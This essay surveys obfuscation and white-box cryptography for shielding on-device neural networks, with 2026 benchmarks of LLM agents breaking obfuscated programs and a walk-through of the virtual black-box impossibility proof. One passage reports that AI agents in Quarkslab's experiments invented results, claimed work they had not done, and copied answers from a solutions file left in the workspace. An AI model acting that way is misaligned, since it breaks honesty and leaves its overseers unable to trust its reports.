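# Software obfuscation and white-box cryptography as protection for machine-learning models on users' devices

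## The attacker who owns the device

Software obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is harder to understand. White-box cryptography is a narrower technique that builds a secret key into a cipher's code so that someone who has the code and can watch it run should still be unable to extract the key. Software companies have used both to guard copy protection, pay television and music, and now have neural networks to protect as well. A company that puts a neural network in a phone app gives a copy to everyone who installs the app, including competitors, but often wants to keep the network's contents secret.

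In Apple's *Integrate on-device AI models into your app using Core AI* (2026), a talk for app developers, an engineer builds an app for learning Chinese vocabulary. The student photographs an object, and a small language model on the phone writes a card with the word, its translation and an example sentence. The model is a version of Qwen with 0.6 billion parameters that anyone can download. A company selling such an app might want a better model. It could fine-tune Qwen by continuing the training on its own material, such as several years of students' sentences with their teachers' corrections, and ship the result. Because the base model is public, the company's secret is the difference that the fine-tuning made.

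### What the phone receives, and why

A model arrives on a phone as a package. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, lists what such packages hold. The architecture specifies which operations the network performs, in which order, and on arrays of what size. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers learned in training, which together with the architecture determine what the network computes. An image classifier also needs its labels, which turn "output 17" into "hummingbird", and a language model needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces. At one byte per weight, the tutoring model is about 600 megabytes.

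A company sometimes ships its own contribution separately from the base model. The toolkit described in Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, which Apple has discontinued for iOS 27 and later, left the phone's built-in language model unchanged and trained a set of small additional matrices, called an adapter. Each adapter took up roughly 160 megabytes. An attacker who finds one does not have to work out which part of the package is valuable.

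The last component is the runtime, the software that loads the model, reserves memory for its intermediate results and sends each operation to the main processor, the graphics processor or a dedicated accelerator. The runtime also adds places where an attacker can find the model. Apple's current framework adapts the model to the particular device on first load and caches the result, so the weights may exist in the download, in the cache and in working memory. A defence that covers only the download leaves the other two copies unprotected.

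*Towards Preserving Server-Side Privacy of On-Device Models* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) gives four reasons to ship a model to users' devices, even though a server could keep it out of an attacker's reach. A local model answers without waiting for the network, keeps the user's data on the device, works offline, and spares the company the expense of computing every answer itself. That expense matters greatly for language models, and Apple's engineer advertises "no cost per token". *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) adds that regulation in fields such as healthcare and finance typically limits the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers.

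The company gains these advantages but loses oversight. Atrey and colleagues point out that a provider can hardly track what people do with a model that runs offline, let alone restrict it. A student who switches the phone to flight mode can ask the tutoring model a million questions without the company knowing about any of them.

### A layer and a key

A neural network is a sequence of layers. A basic layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers *x*, by a matrix of weights *W* and adds a list of biases *b*, which are learned, as the weights are. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function *g* to each number in the result, so the output is *g*(*Wx* + *b*). A common choice of *g* is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

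Suppose a layer with two neurons receives the input (2, 1). The first neuron has weights (1, −3) and bias 0.5, so it computes 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The second has weights (0.5, 1) and bias 0, so it computes 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The next layer receives (0, 2). The function *g* and the order of the steps are usually public, and the secret is the six learned numbers. Language models also contain other operations, but nearly all their parameters are in weight matrices like this layer's.

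Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's answers unchanged. Many different sets of weights therefore compute the same function, which affects what an attacker can hope to learn.

A cipher is a much smaller object. It is a procedure that uses a key to turn readable data into apparent gibberish and back. In AES, the standard cipher for most purposes, the procedure is public and secrecy depends entirely on the key, which is 128 bits (16 bytes) long in the common version. A person without the key would have to try up to 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities, which is infeasible.

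Encrypting the model file is not enough to protect the tutoring company's model, because the app has to decrypt the file before the model can answer anything. The app needs a 16-byte key to do this, so the company has to hide that key on the same phone. Once the app has decrypted the file, all 600 megabytes of the model are exposed again.

### Total access

Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002) named this situation the "white-box attack context" in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation*. They worked at Cloakware, a Canadian company, and were thinking mainly of films, music and books that customers use on their own machines. They assumed that the attack software runs with full privileges on the same machine as the cipher and has complete access to its code, that it can observe the cipher running with the key in place, and that it can see and alter every internal detail. Under these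 conditions, an ordinary implementation of even the strongest cipher offers essentially no security, because an attacker can read the key at the moment of use with a simple debugger (a tool for pausing a program and looking at its memory).

A white-box attacker controls the device and can read, stop, alter and rerun the program at will. Some defences that work well elsewhere fail against this attacker. For example, a program might mix fresh random numbers into its calculations so that no two runs look alike, but Bos and Michiels, of the chip maker NXP, observe that this attacker can switch off the source of randomness.

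Two weaker positions are useful for comparison. An attacker with black-box access, such as a customer of an online service, can only submit inputs and see outputs. Cryptographers long assumed that attackers had no more access than this. *White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019) recounts how the assumption failed in the late 1990s, when researchers showed that a device's timing or power consumption could reveal its key. That work led to the grey-box model, in which some information leaks from the inside. A grey-box attack on software uses traces of a running program, such as the values in its memory or the wrong answers it gives after an induced fault, and does not require the attacker to understand the code first. A phone's owner can carry out such an attack without laboratory equipment. Grey-box methods are therefore also available to a white-box attacker, and they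 often take the least effort.

This attacker is very realistic for a model in an app. Huang and colleagues distinguish the strong assumption that an attacker can interfere with another person's phone from the easy assumption that an attacker can run the app on a phone they have bought and prepared for the purpose. Stealing a model requires only the second. It also has to succeed only once, because every customer of the tutoring app holds the same weights, and the most capable customers can share what they extract with the rest.

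Machine-learning researchers use "white-box" differently. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the term for complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes knowledge of the training data as well. In this kind of white-box attack, the attacker usually uses the known weights to calculate a small change to an image or sentence that makes the model get it wrong. The attack assumes that the attacker already has the weights, whereas for cryptographers the open question is how the attacker could get them. One could say that the cryptographers' white-box attacker, on succeeding, gains the knowledge that machine-learning researchers assume at the start. "Grey-box" also has a different meaning in machine learning, where NIST uses it for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

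Atrey and colleagues use yet another definition. They call a model in a web page's code white-box and a model in a mobile app's compiled code black-box, because the app's user ordinarily sees only the output. Both are white-box under the cryptographers' definition, which is the relevant one for protecting models, because the phone's owner can open the compiled code too.

### Four things an attacker may want

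Whether a defence protects a model depends on what the attacker wants. It is useful to distinguish four goals, because different defences fail against each.

The most obvious thing an attacker may want is the exact weights. With these in an ordinary file, a competitor could train the tutoring model further, shrink it or build it into another product without any of the company's code. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) treats this goal as unattainable for someone who can only query the model, because the rescaling described above changes the weights without changing the model's answers. At best, that person can obtain a functionally equivalent network, one that gives the same output as the original on every input. The phone's owner does not have this limitation because the weights are stored on the phone. Reading them out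 defeats file encryption and any obfuscated format or disguise for the weights, since these protections exist to keep the weights unreadable.

An attacker with a more modest aim wants only a working copy of the model. They move it to another device or app, together with the code that decrypts and runs it, without learning any of the weights. Cryptographers call this code lifting. Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography*, argue that hiding a key achieves little in most applications if people can copy the whole program around it. In their view, even virtual black-box obfuscation, an ideal under which code reveals nothing beyond what black-box access would, is not enough, because the copied program still runs. Code lifting defeats every defence that only hides information. Binding, which makes the program depend on a particular device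 or on the app around it, can help.

The attacker may also want a surrogate model, a network of their own that performs about as well as the original. The usual method is to collect inputs, run them through the app, and train on the answers. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish accuracy, the share of inputs on which the surrogate is right, from fidelity, the share on which it agrees with the original, errors included. A rival tutoring app needs only accuracy, which is easier to achieve because the surrogate does not have to reproduce the original's mistakes. The rival can also start from the same public base model. Neither hiding nor binding prevents this attack, since the attacker only uses the app on the phone it was meant for. The natural countermeasure is to count and limit queries, which is straightforward on a server, but the company has no dependable place to count them on an offline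 phone.

Some attackers want only to learn enough about the model to mount another attack, such as crafting misleading inputs or recovering training data. NIST lists several attacks on training data, including membership inference, which determines whether a given record was in the training set, and training-data extraction, which recovers records from a generative model. In the tutoring app, the records are students' sentences, so these attacks would harm the students as much as the company.

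Secrecy fails as a safety measure against these attackers. NIST notes that attackers can carry out membership inference and some forms of data reconstruction through queries alone. They can sometimes create misleading inputs without the shipped weights too, by using a closely related model. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this type that identified the public models behind Android apps, built misleading inputs using similar models, and succeeded against 38 of 53 apps. Watermarks, hidden marks that let a company later prove a stolen model is its own, don't help here because these attackers don't need to redistribute the model.

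### Computing with what is hidden

The main alternative to concealment in software is a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a hardware-isolated part of a processor. The rest of the device, including the operating system, is not supposed to be able to read its memory. The usual example is TrustZone, found in the Arm processors of most phones. The company sends the model encrypted, and the TEE decrypts and runs it. As long as the hardware isolation holds, the phone's owner no longer has white-box access to what happens inside the TEE.

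Secure memory is scarce, however, and the accelerators that make large networks fast often lie outside it. Many designs therefore use partitioned execution, in which an untrusted processor computes the heavy layers with disguised weights and the TEE does the small remaining steps. Some research systems run an entire language model inside the TEE. Huang and colleagues report that one of them, TZ-LLM, lengthens the wait for the first piece of output by 5 to 28 per cent. But they also find that phones still lack a widely adopted TEE system that app developers could use without special effort, so a company like the one in the example cannot count on having one.

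To answer a student, a phone without a TEE must compute *Wx* + *b* in memory the attacker can read. If it uses the true *W*, the attacker can copy *W* at that moment. If it uses a disguised substitute that leads to the same answers, the attacker can copy the substitute and the code that makes it work, or study how they fit together. Huang and colleagues see this as the limit of all model obfuscation, because the hidden parts have to combine into the original function whenever the app runs, and they leave recoverable traces as they do.

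Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the phone could in principle run the model without ever holding a readable weight. The answer would also be encrypted, however, and if the company put the decryption key on the phone, the owner could use it to decrypt the weights as well. Atrey and colleagues, who consider homomorphic encryption for this purpose, would leave the key with the provider. The phone would then have to contact the provider for each new answer, so the model would not work offline. The encrypted arithmetic also requires extra computation.

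## Code obfuscation and how it is undone

The tutoring company from the example has to leave a 16-byte key, and the code that uses it, on phones it does not control. The usual remedy is an obfuscator, which obfuscates code automatically. Companies have used obfuscators for decades, so there is a long record of how they work and how attackers get past them.

Collberg, Thomborson and Low set out much of the field's vocabulary in *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (1997). Researchers still use four measures that go back to their work. Potency is the degree to which a transformation confuses a human reader. It equals *E*(*P′*)/*E*(*P*) − 1, where *P* is the original program, *P′* is the obfuscated one and *E* is some measure of complexity, such as the number of branches. A transformation that increases a function's branches from 10 to 30 has a potency of 2. Resilience is the degree to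 which the transformation withstands an automatic deobfuscator. It depends on how long a programmer needs to write the deobfuscator and how long the deobfuscator takes to run. Cost is the extra time and memory that the obfuscated program uses. Stealth is how well the new code blends in with the code around it, since odd-looking code attracts attention.

A transformation can have high potency but almost no resilience. For example, adding a thousand lines of code that never run would make a program much harder for a person to read, but a tool may be able to delete them quickly.

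### Five transformations of one function

Suppose the app stores its key in altered form and restores each byte with this function:

```
keyByte(stored):
    k = stored + 7
    if k > 255:
        k = k - 256
    return k
```

The function adds 7 and wraps the result around to stay between 0 and 255. A stored 10 becomes 17, and a stored 250 becomes 1. The company ships the function as machine code, but a decompiler can turn that back into something close to these lines. An attacker who finds them can work out the key in a minute.

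Renaming replaces `keyByte`, `stored` and `k` with meaningless names such as `a`, `b` and `c`. It adds no work at run time, and common protection tools do it routinely; *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) gives ProGuard as an example. No tool can restore the original names with certainty, because the shipped program no longer contains them. But an attacker can work out what the code does without them by dynamic tracing, which means running the program and recording the values it reads, computes and passes on. A trace would show this function taking numbers from storage and passing its results to a cipher, which would reveal its purpose.

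An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the obfuscator knows in advance but an analyst has to work out. For example, the obfuscator might insert the line "if *b* × (*b* + 1) is odd, set *c* to 3*b* − 91". One of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so the product is never odd and the line never takes effect, but a reader still has to consider it. Analysts usually remove such predicates with symbolic execution, in which a tool runs the program on an unknown *b* instead of a particular number and collects the conditions that lead to each branch. A solver then checks whether any value of *b* satisfies them. Here none does, so the tool can delete the branch. The method becomes impractical when there are too many paths to check, and thirty independent branches in a row give about a billion.

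Control-flow flattening hides the order of the steps. The obfuscator cuts the function into blocks, puts them all inside one loop and uses an extra variable to choose the next block:

```
state = 1
repeat:
    if state is 1:  c = b + 7;    state = 2 if c > 255, otherwise 3
    if state is 2:  c = c - 256;  state = 3
    if state is 3:  return c
```

Flattened code is easy to follow with three blocks, but hard with three hundred and with state numbers that the program computes in roundabout ways. A trace shows the order of the blocks in one run. Symbolic execution of each block gives its possible successors, which a tool can use to reconstruct the original structure. D810, an add-on for a popular decompiler, does this by combining simulated execution with pattern matching. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (April 2026), a benchmark, measured how closely the wording of the recovered code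 matched that of the original. Flattened code scored 27 per cent before deobfuscation and 83 per cent after D810. The best language model tested reached 49 per cent, although the models dated from 2024 and 2025.

Mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions disguise a calculation by combining ordinary arithmetic with operations on individual bits. For example, *b* + 7 equals (*b* xor 7) + 2 × (*b* and 7). The "xor" adds the two numbers bit by bit without carrying, and the "and" finds the positions where a carry arises. For *b* = 10, this gives 13 + 2 × 2 = 17, the same as 10 + 7. An obfuscator can repeat such substitutions until one addition becomes an expression a page long.

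Algebraic simplification reverses them. The tool GooMBA applies known identities and uses a solver to confirm that the shorter expression gives the same result for every input. Other tools, such as QSynth, also use program synthesis: they record what an expression returns for sample inputs and search for a short formula that fits. This works well because the difficulty depends mainly on the original calculation, and the samples fit *b* + 7 however long the obfuscated expression is.

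Virtualisation translates the function into instructions for a private interpreter. `keyByte` might become the list 4, 7, 9, 255, 256, 2, where 4 means "add the next number", 9 means "if the result exceeds the next number, subtract the one after it", and 2 means "return". The app ships the list with an interpreter that reads each code in turn and runs the matching routine, so a decompiler shows the interpreter but not the function.

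To undo this, an analyst works out what each of the interpreter's routines does, then translates the list back into ordinary code. Most researchers start from a trace, according to *Static Detection of Core Structures in Tigress Virtualization-Based Obfuscation* (2026), because running the program reveals values that are hard to determine by reading it. *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026) presents a tool that reduces small programs protected with VMProtect 3.5.1, a widely used commercial product, to formulas for the values they compute. An attacker can also obtain the obfuscator itself, feed it chosen instructions and learn from the output, as Li and colleagues did with commercial products in *Chosen-Instruction Attack Against Commercial Code Virtualization Obfuscators* (2022).

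Virtualisation makes code much slower, because the interpreter runs many machine instructions for each original one. That slowdown is acceptable for `keyByte` but hardly for the matrix multiplications of a neural network.

An attacker who only wants the key may not have to undo any of this obfuscation. They can run the obfuscated `keyByte` on each of the sixteen stored bytes and record the outputs.

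### Effort as evidence

There is no proof that these transformations hold. Nobody has proved that AES is unbreakable either, but its design is public and cryptographers have attacked it since the late 1990s. They also know how the work of trying every key grows, since each additional bit doubles it. Obfuscators lack such a rule. Their designs are often private and change between versions, and nobody can calculate in advance how much work another layer adds. (Cryptographers have also studied obfuscation with provable guarantees, but the commercial tools do not offer any.)

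A vendor can therefore only report how hard particular attackers tried. *The Mythos Era* (Bear, 2026) gives an example from Thales, which sells software protection. Claude Opus 4.7 used 970 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on a protected application as a successful analysis of the unprotected version had taken, and then recommended giving up. This was one model's attempt in June 2026, and the test could not show whether a different method would have needed a thousandth of the effort.

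Controlled studies have the same limitation, but they give an idea of how long the delay is. In *ShieldedCode* (January 2026), which proposes its own obfuscator, twelve graduate students in computer security and three professionals analysed twenty virtualised functions. They succeeded 67 per cent of the time against VMProtect 3.7, and successful attempts took 3.4 hours on average. The paper also mentions a limit of 30 to 45 minutes per function, which is hard to reconcile with that average, so I would treat the 3.4 hours as a rough order of magnitude.

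Obfuscation also hinders analysis tools. In the same study, the symbolic-execution tool angr completed only 31 per cent of its runs on VMProtect's output. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) cites an older experiment by Banescu and colleagues in which virtualisation and flattening together increased a solver's time on one problem from 7.5 to 438 seconds. The solver took 58 times as long but still finished in about seven minutes.

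### Language models and agents in 2026

The delays above depend on scarce expert time, and language models have begun to do the experts' work. An agent, which is a language model that operates tools by itself, can run a decompiler or a debugger, write a script, and choose its next step from the results.

Agents now read unprotected code about as well as experts do. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, October 2026) gave nine models two small programs that 48 people had already analysed. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the ten best people on each program, on a seven-point scale. They took about 11 minutes per program, while the best people took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. The programs were not obfuscated, so the result applies mainly to the parts of an app that a company leaves unprotected.

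AI agents often crack small obfuscated programs as well. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, May 2026) tested agents on "crackmes", practice programs that accept only a correct password, serial number or file. Agents had five minutes for each of twelve crackmes generated for the benchmark from a few dozen lines of source code apiece. GPT-5.5 solved eleven, including one with opaque predicates, one with a small private interpreter and one that decrypted its checks only at run time. It cost 86 cents per task on average. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 five. On eight messier crackmes from outside sources, the three models solved only three, two and one, respectively.

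Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* shows how much individual transformations add to the cost of an attack. In April 2026 the lab's researchers hid an eight-character password in a small program, protected the program in different ways with the academic obfuscator Tigress, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the password without running the program. The model solved 8 of the 20 versions that produced a result. The table lists a selection of versions and includes the cost of a second run at Tigress's most aggressive settings where there was one.

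| Protection | Outcome | Cost and time | Cost at aggressive settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Solved | $0.43, 2 min | $0.36 (control) |
| Mixed Boolean-arithmetic | Solved | $0.47, 2 min | $0.71 |
| Flattening | Solved | $1.27, 7 min | $1.69 |
| Flattening and mixed Boolean-arithmetic | Solved | $1.47, 8 min | $6.60 |
| Virtualisation | Solved | $6.00, 25 min | $5.07 |
| Machine code generated at run time | Failed | $5.90, 32 min | – |
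| Two nested layers of virtualisation | Failed | about $6, stopped early | – |

The researchers retested six of the seven protections that the model had beaten, this time at aggressive settings, and the model beat all six again. Virtualisation became slightly cheaper to break. Combining layers worked better, and the model failed on all seven of the heaviest combinations. However, a supervising model stopped most of those attempts after only a few dollars had been spent, because it judged that they were not making progress. An attacker who wants a valuable model can spend far more and can also run the program.

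Larger programs are a harder test. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), as updated on 1 September, contains 262 versions, some protected and some not, of 19 purpose-written programs averaging about 17,000 lines. Each version comes with six tasks. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six for 66 per cent of the network-program versions but only 8 per cent of the malware versions.

Protection worked much better on some programs than on others. On the four malware programs, GPT-5.6 Sol completed between two and five tasks when the code was optimised and stripped of names but otherwise unprotected. With protection added, it scored zero on 27 of 32 versions. But on a network program written in Go, it completed every task for seven of eight protected versions, at a cost of $29 to $61 each, compared with $32 for the unprotected version. A company that buys the same protection cannot easily predict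 how well it will work on its own app.

### How agents fail

*Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara et al., 2026) tested agents available in December 2025 on 24 challenges from that year's hacking competitions and studied their failures. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19. With a decompiler, Claude Code solved 15 and Codex CLI solved 14. Removing the decompiler made little difference, so code that only confuses decompilers is a weak defence. The agents tended to default to familiar methods, trust misleading clues, lose track of earlier findings and persist with plans that were not working. Several were misled by a decoy function that the program never ran. All of them failed one challenge that was very difficult to debug.

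More money does not reliably fix these failures. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 challenges, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 62 per cent. On the harder challenges, failed runs usually recovered the program's structure but got stuck identifying its algorithm. Larger budgets or instructions to persist fixed only 10 to 15 per cent of the failures they targeted. Obfuscation also makes code longer, which can be an obstacle because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Doria and colleagues found that even without obfuscation, 2 to 39 per cent of real programs, depending on the type, exceeded a million-token context window.

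But agents can succeed without understanding the protection. In August 2026, Quarkslab, which itself develops obfuscation, described two weeks of experiments in *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to*. Its researchers asked Claude models, up to Opus 5, to recover hidden text from protected programs. The agents found the decoding routine, copied it out and ran it without removing any protection, as in the shortcut for `keyByte` above. Recovery took about 45 minutes on average.

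Quarkslab also caught agents inventing results. Some reported work they had not done, and one took its answers from a file of solutions that the researchers had left in its workspace. The company suggests exploiting this tendency by having a program return a plausible wrong answer when it detects an analyst. That could work well for a secret that is hard to check, but an attacker can easily check a model key by trying it on the encrypted file and seeing whether it produces a working model.

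Elastic's researchers quickly wrote new defences against Claude with Claude's help. One wrapped the program in 100,000 layers of encryption, and an agent that could only read the code ran out of budget. But the phone has to decrypt every layer whenever the app starts, so its owner can wait for it to finish and then read the program from memory.

In these results, breaking one or two standard layers of obfuscation around a short function cost a few dollars and took less than an hour, whereas *ShieldedCode* measured hours of skilled work. The comparison is loose because the obfuscators and tasks differed. Tests up to September 2026 show no comparable drop in effort for large programs with several strong protections. But these results become outdated quickly. GPT-5.5 completed 11 per cent of the network programs in Vals AI's benchmark, and its successor completed 66 per cent.

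### Buying time

The best argument for obfuscation is that delaying attackers can be enough. A key that unlocks tonight's football match is worth little tomorrow, so a broadcaster only needs to protect it for a few hours. If a company re-obfuscates its software and ships the new version every month, attackers have to adapt their tools each time, while the company only has to run its obfuscator again.

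Variation between copies makes attacks harder to repeat. If each customer receives a different private interpreter, a tool built for one copy fails on the next. This helps when an attacker has to break many copies, for example to disable the licence check on each. In a conference talk, *Deobfuscation in the Age of Agentic Reverse Engineering*, Altamura (2026) proposes such variation as a defence against AI agents, along with layers so intertwined that an attacker cannot remove them one at a time.

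Neither measure does much to protect a secret that stays the same for years. Suppose the tutoring company re-obfuscates its app every month, an attack takes three months, and the fine-tuned model keeps its commercial value for three years. An attacker who starts on the January version has the weights in April, with 33 months of value left. The February and March versions don't prevent this, because the attacker can keep working on the January copy. Changing the encryption key doesn't either, since the January key still decrypts the January file. Variation between customers also fails, because every copy contains the same weights and the attacker can pick whichever looks weakest.

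Delaying an attacker is worth more if the company improves the model quickly. If each quarter's version is clearly better than the last, a three-month delay keeps a thief one version behind. But the company cannot recall the copies it has already shipped, so an attacker whose agent fails today can keep the file and try again next year with a better agent.

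## Virtual black-box obfuscation and why it is impossible in general

Proving that an obfuscator works requires a definition of success. The most ambitious one is virtual black-box obfuscation (VBB), the ideal mentioned earlier, in which an attacker learns no more from the code than from black-box access. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2012; first version 2001) made this definition precise and proved that no obfuscator can meet it for every program.

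### The definition

An obfuscator *O* takes a program *P* and produces a new program *O*(*P*). A virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscator must meet three conditions. The first is that *O*(*P*) computes the same function as *P*. The second is that *O*(*P*) is longer and slower than *P* by at most a polynomial factor. For example, a program of 1,000 steps may grow to 1,000<sup>2</sup> (one million) steps, but not to 2<sup>1000</sup>.

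The remaining condition is about secrecy. For every efficient attacker *A* who reads the obfuscated code, there must be an efficient simulator *S* that has only black-box access to *P* and does almost exactly as well:

|Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*<sup>*P*</sup>(|*P*|) = 1]| ≤ *α*(|*P*|)

Here |*P*| is the size of the program, which the simulator may take as input, and the superscript stands for black-box access to *P*. "Efficient" means that the running time grows polynomially. The error *α* must be negligible, meaning that as the program grows, it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial, such as 1/|*P*|<sup>2</sup>.

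The attacker *A* and the simulator *S* each output a single bit, such as the answer to "Is the first bit of the key a 1?" Barak and colleagues chose this limit to make the obfuscator's task as easy as possible. An attacker who could output anything could output the working program *O*(*P*) itself, which a simulator often cannot reproduce from queries alone. Their proof that even the one-bit version is impossible in general also rules out every stronger version.

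If the tutoring company could obfuscate its decryption routine in this way, a phone's owner could learn only as much about the 16-byte key as they could by submitting data and looking at the results, which for a good cipher is practically nothing. But the owner could still run the routine on the encrypted model file and get the weights, so the company would have to obfuscate the decryption and the whole network together as one program.

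### The proof for a pair of programs

Barak and colleagues begin with two programs, *C* and *D*, which contain the same two secret random *k*-bit numbers, *a* and *b*. *C* returns *b* on the input *a* and 0 on every other input. *D* takes a program as input, runs it on *a*, and returns 1 if the result is *b* and 0 otherwise.

With *k* = 4, the secrets lie between 0 and 15. Let *a* be 11 and *b* be 6. Then *C*(11) = 6, and *C* returns 0 for the other fifteen inputs. If someone gives *D* a program that always returns 3, *D* runs it on 11, gets 3 instead of 6, and returns 0. A program that subtracts 5 from its input would pass the test, because 11 − 5 = 6.

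An attacker who holds the code of both programs can run *D* on *C*. *D* runs *C* on 11, gets 6 and returns 1. Obfuscation does not prevent this, because *O*(*C*) still turns 11 into 6 and *O*(*D*) still tests for that. The attacker does not have to find either number or understand the code.

If we replace *C* with a program *Z* that returns 0 on every input, running *D* on *Z* gives 1 only if *b* happens to be 0, which has a chance of 1 in 16. The attacker's method always returns 1 for *C*, so it tells the two programs apart with a probability gap of 15/16.

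Someone with black-box access can submit numbers to the first box and programs to the second. They cannot submit the first box to the second, because *D* needs the text of a program and they have no text that behaves like *C*. If they guess, a number submitted to the first box has a 1/16 chance of being *a*, and a program they write themselves has the same chance of turning *a* into *b*. As long as every answer is 0, they see exactly what they would see if the first box contained *Z*. After four queries, they can therefore tell *C* from *Z* with a gap of at most 4/16.

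With four-bit secrets, anyone can try all sixteen inputs, but guessing quickly becomes harder as *k* grows. With 128-bit secrets, a trillion black-box queries succeed with a probability of less than one in 10<sup>26</sup>, whereas an attacker who has the code still needs only one run. To match that attacker, a simulator would have to return 1 for *C* and almost always 0 for *Z*, and no efficient simulator can do this because it cannot tell them apart. Therefore, no obfuscator can meet the definition for this pair.

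The proof also uses the polynomial bound on slowdown. *D* cannot run every program to the end, since some never stop, so it stops after a fixed number of steps and returns 0. If *O*(*C*) could be arbitrarily slow, it might not finish within this limit, and *D* would wrongly return 0. Because the slowdown is polynomial, the designer of *D* can set the limit high enough that *O*(*C*) always finishes.

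### Merging the two programs

The definition concerns a single program, so Barak and colleagues merge *C* and *D* into a program *F* with one extra input bit. *F* behaves like *C* when the bit is 0 and like *D* when it is 1. An attacker who receives *O*(*F*) makes two copies, fixes the bit at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and runs the second copy on the first. The rest of the argument is unchanged, because black-box access to *F* is equivalent to black-box access to *C* and *D*.

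*Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Block, 2026), a set of lecture slides, gives a more compact version with a third secret, *c*. A single program *P* returns *b* on the input *a*, returns *c* if its input is the text of a program that turns *a* into *b*, and otherwise returns nothing. Suppose *a* is 11, *b* is 6 and *c* is 13. Since *P* turns 11 into 6, running *P* on its own text gives 13. An obfuscated copy also turns 11 into 6, so running that copy on its own text gives 13 too. Someone who can only make *q* queries gets any output with a probability of at most about 2*q*/2<sup>*k*</sup>, because each query can succeed in two ways.

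### The extra step for circuits

Cryptographers usually want such results for circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates with a fixed number of input bits. The two halves that an attacker cuts out of *O*(*F*) are about equally large, and a circuit's description is longer than its input. The half that behaves like *C* is therefore too large to be fed into the half that behaves like *D*, so the attack does not work on circuits as it stands.

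Barak and colleagues solve this by letting the attacker feed *C* to *D* one gate at a time. The new *D* contains an encryption key and does three jobs:

- It gives out each bit of *a* in encrypted form.
- It takes two encrypted bits and a logical operation, and returns the encrypted result.
- It takes *k* encrypted bits and returns *a* if they decrypt to *b*.

Every request is short, however large *C* is.

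For example, let *a* be the two bits 10 and *b* the two bits 11. Suppose *C* has one gate, which computes "the first bit is 1 and the second is 0" and sends the result to both outputs. *C* then turns 10 into 11 and everything else into 00. The attacker gets the two bits of *a* from *D* in encrypted form and cannot read them. They read the gate's operation from the code of *C*, submit it to *D* with the encrypted bits, and receive an encrypted 1. They submit this encrypted 1 twice, once for each output. *D* decrypts the pair to 11, which is *b*, and returns *a*, which is 10. The attacker runs *C* on 10, gets 11 instead of 00, and knows that they have *C* and not *Z*. If the obfuscator has turned the one gate into a million, the attacker makes a million requests, one for each gate.

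Someone with black-box access can make the same requests to *D*, but cannot see the gates of *C* to follow them. They get only encrypted bits, which are useless to them if the encryption is secure. Secure encryption of this kind exists if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The proof for circuits therefore assumes that one-way functions exist.

For obfuscators that run in polynomial time, Barak and colleagues can drop the assumption that one-way functions exist. Such an obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function, since obfuscating a program that contains a random secret would be easy and recovering the secret from the result would be hard. The proof above would then apply and rule the obfuscator out.

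### How far the impossibility reaches

A further version of the construction yields programs whose complete source code an attacker can reconstruct from any efficient program that computes the same function. The reconstruction takes time roughly quadratic in that program's running time. With only black-box access, the same attacker cannot even distinguish one particular bit of the source from a random bit. Giving the obfuscator unlimited computing time does not prevent the leak, because it comes from the function itself and not from how the obfuscator disguises it.

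Barak and colleagues extended the impossibility result, again assuming only one-way functions, to obfuscators that make occasional mistakes. The obfuscated program must be right on each input with high probability over the obfuscator's own random choices. Such an obfuscator could defeat the gate-by-gate attack by placing its errors on exactly the requests that the attacker would make for that particular circuit. They therefore redesigned *D* so that the attacker adds a random number to each request, which makes the encrypted bits in later requests unpredictable. Two bits and a logical operation allow only 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 combinations, so if the obfuscated program errs with probability *ε* on each input, a gate request fails with probability at most 64*ε*. At an error rate of one in a million, the gate requests for a thousand-gate circuit would all succeed at least 93 per cent of the time.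 They left open whether an obfuscator could exist that has to be right only on most inputs from some given distribution, such as the uniform one.

Restricting the programs to very simple ones does not help much either. Barak and colleagues fitted their counterexample into TC0, the class of constant-depth threshold circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, and "constant depth" means that the number of layers does not grow with the length of the input. The counterexample needed a pseudorandom function (a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key) that these circuits can compute, and Naor and Reingold had built one. Its security rests on the assumption that Blum integers are hard to factor. These are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 3 × 7 = 21. A standard assumption about the Diffie–Hellman problem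 would also suffice. Threshold gates resemble neurons, which raises the question, taken up later, of whether the theorem applies to neural networks.

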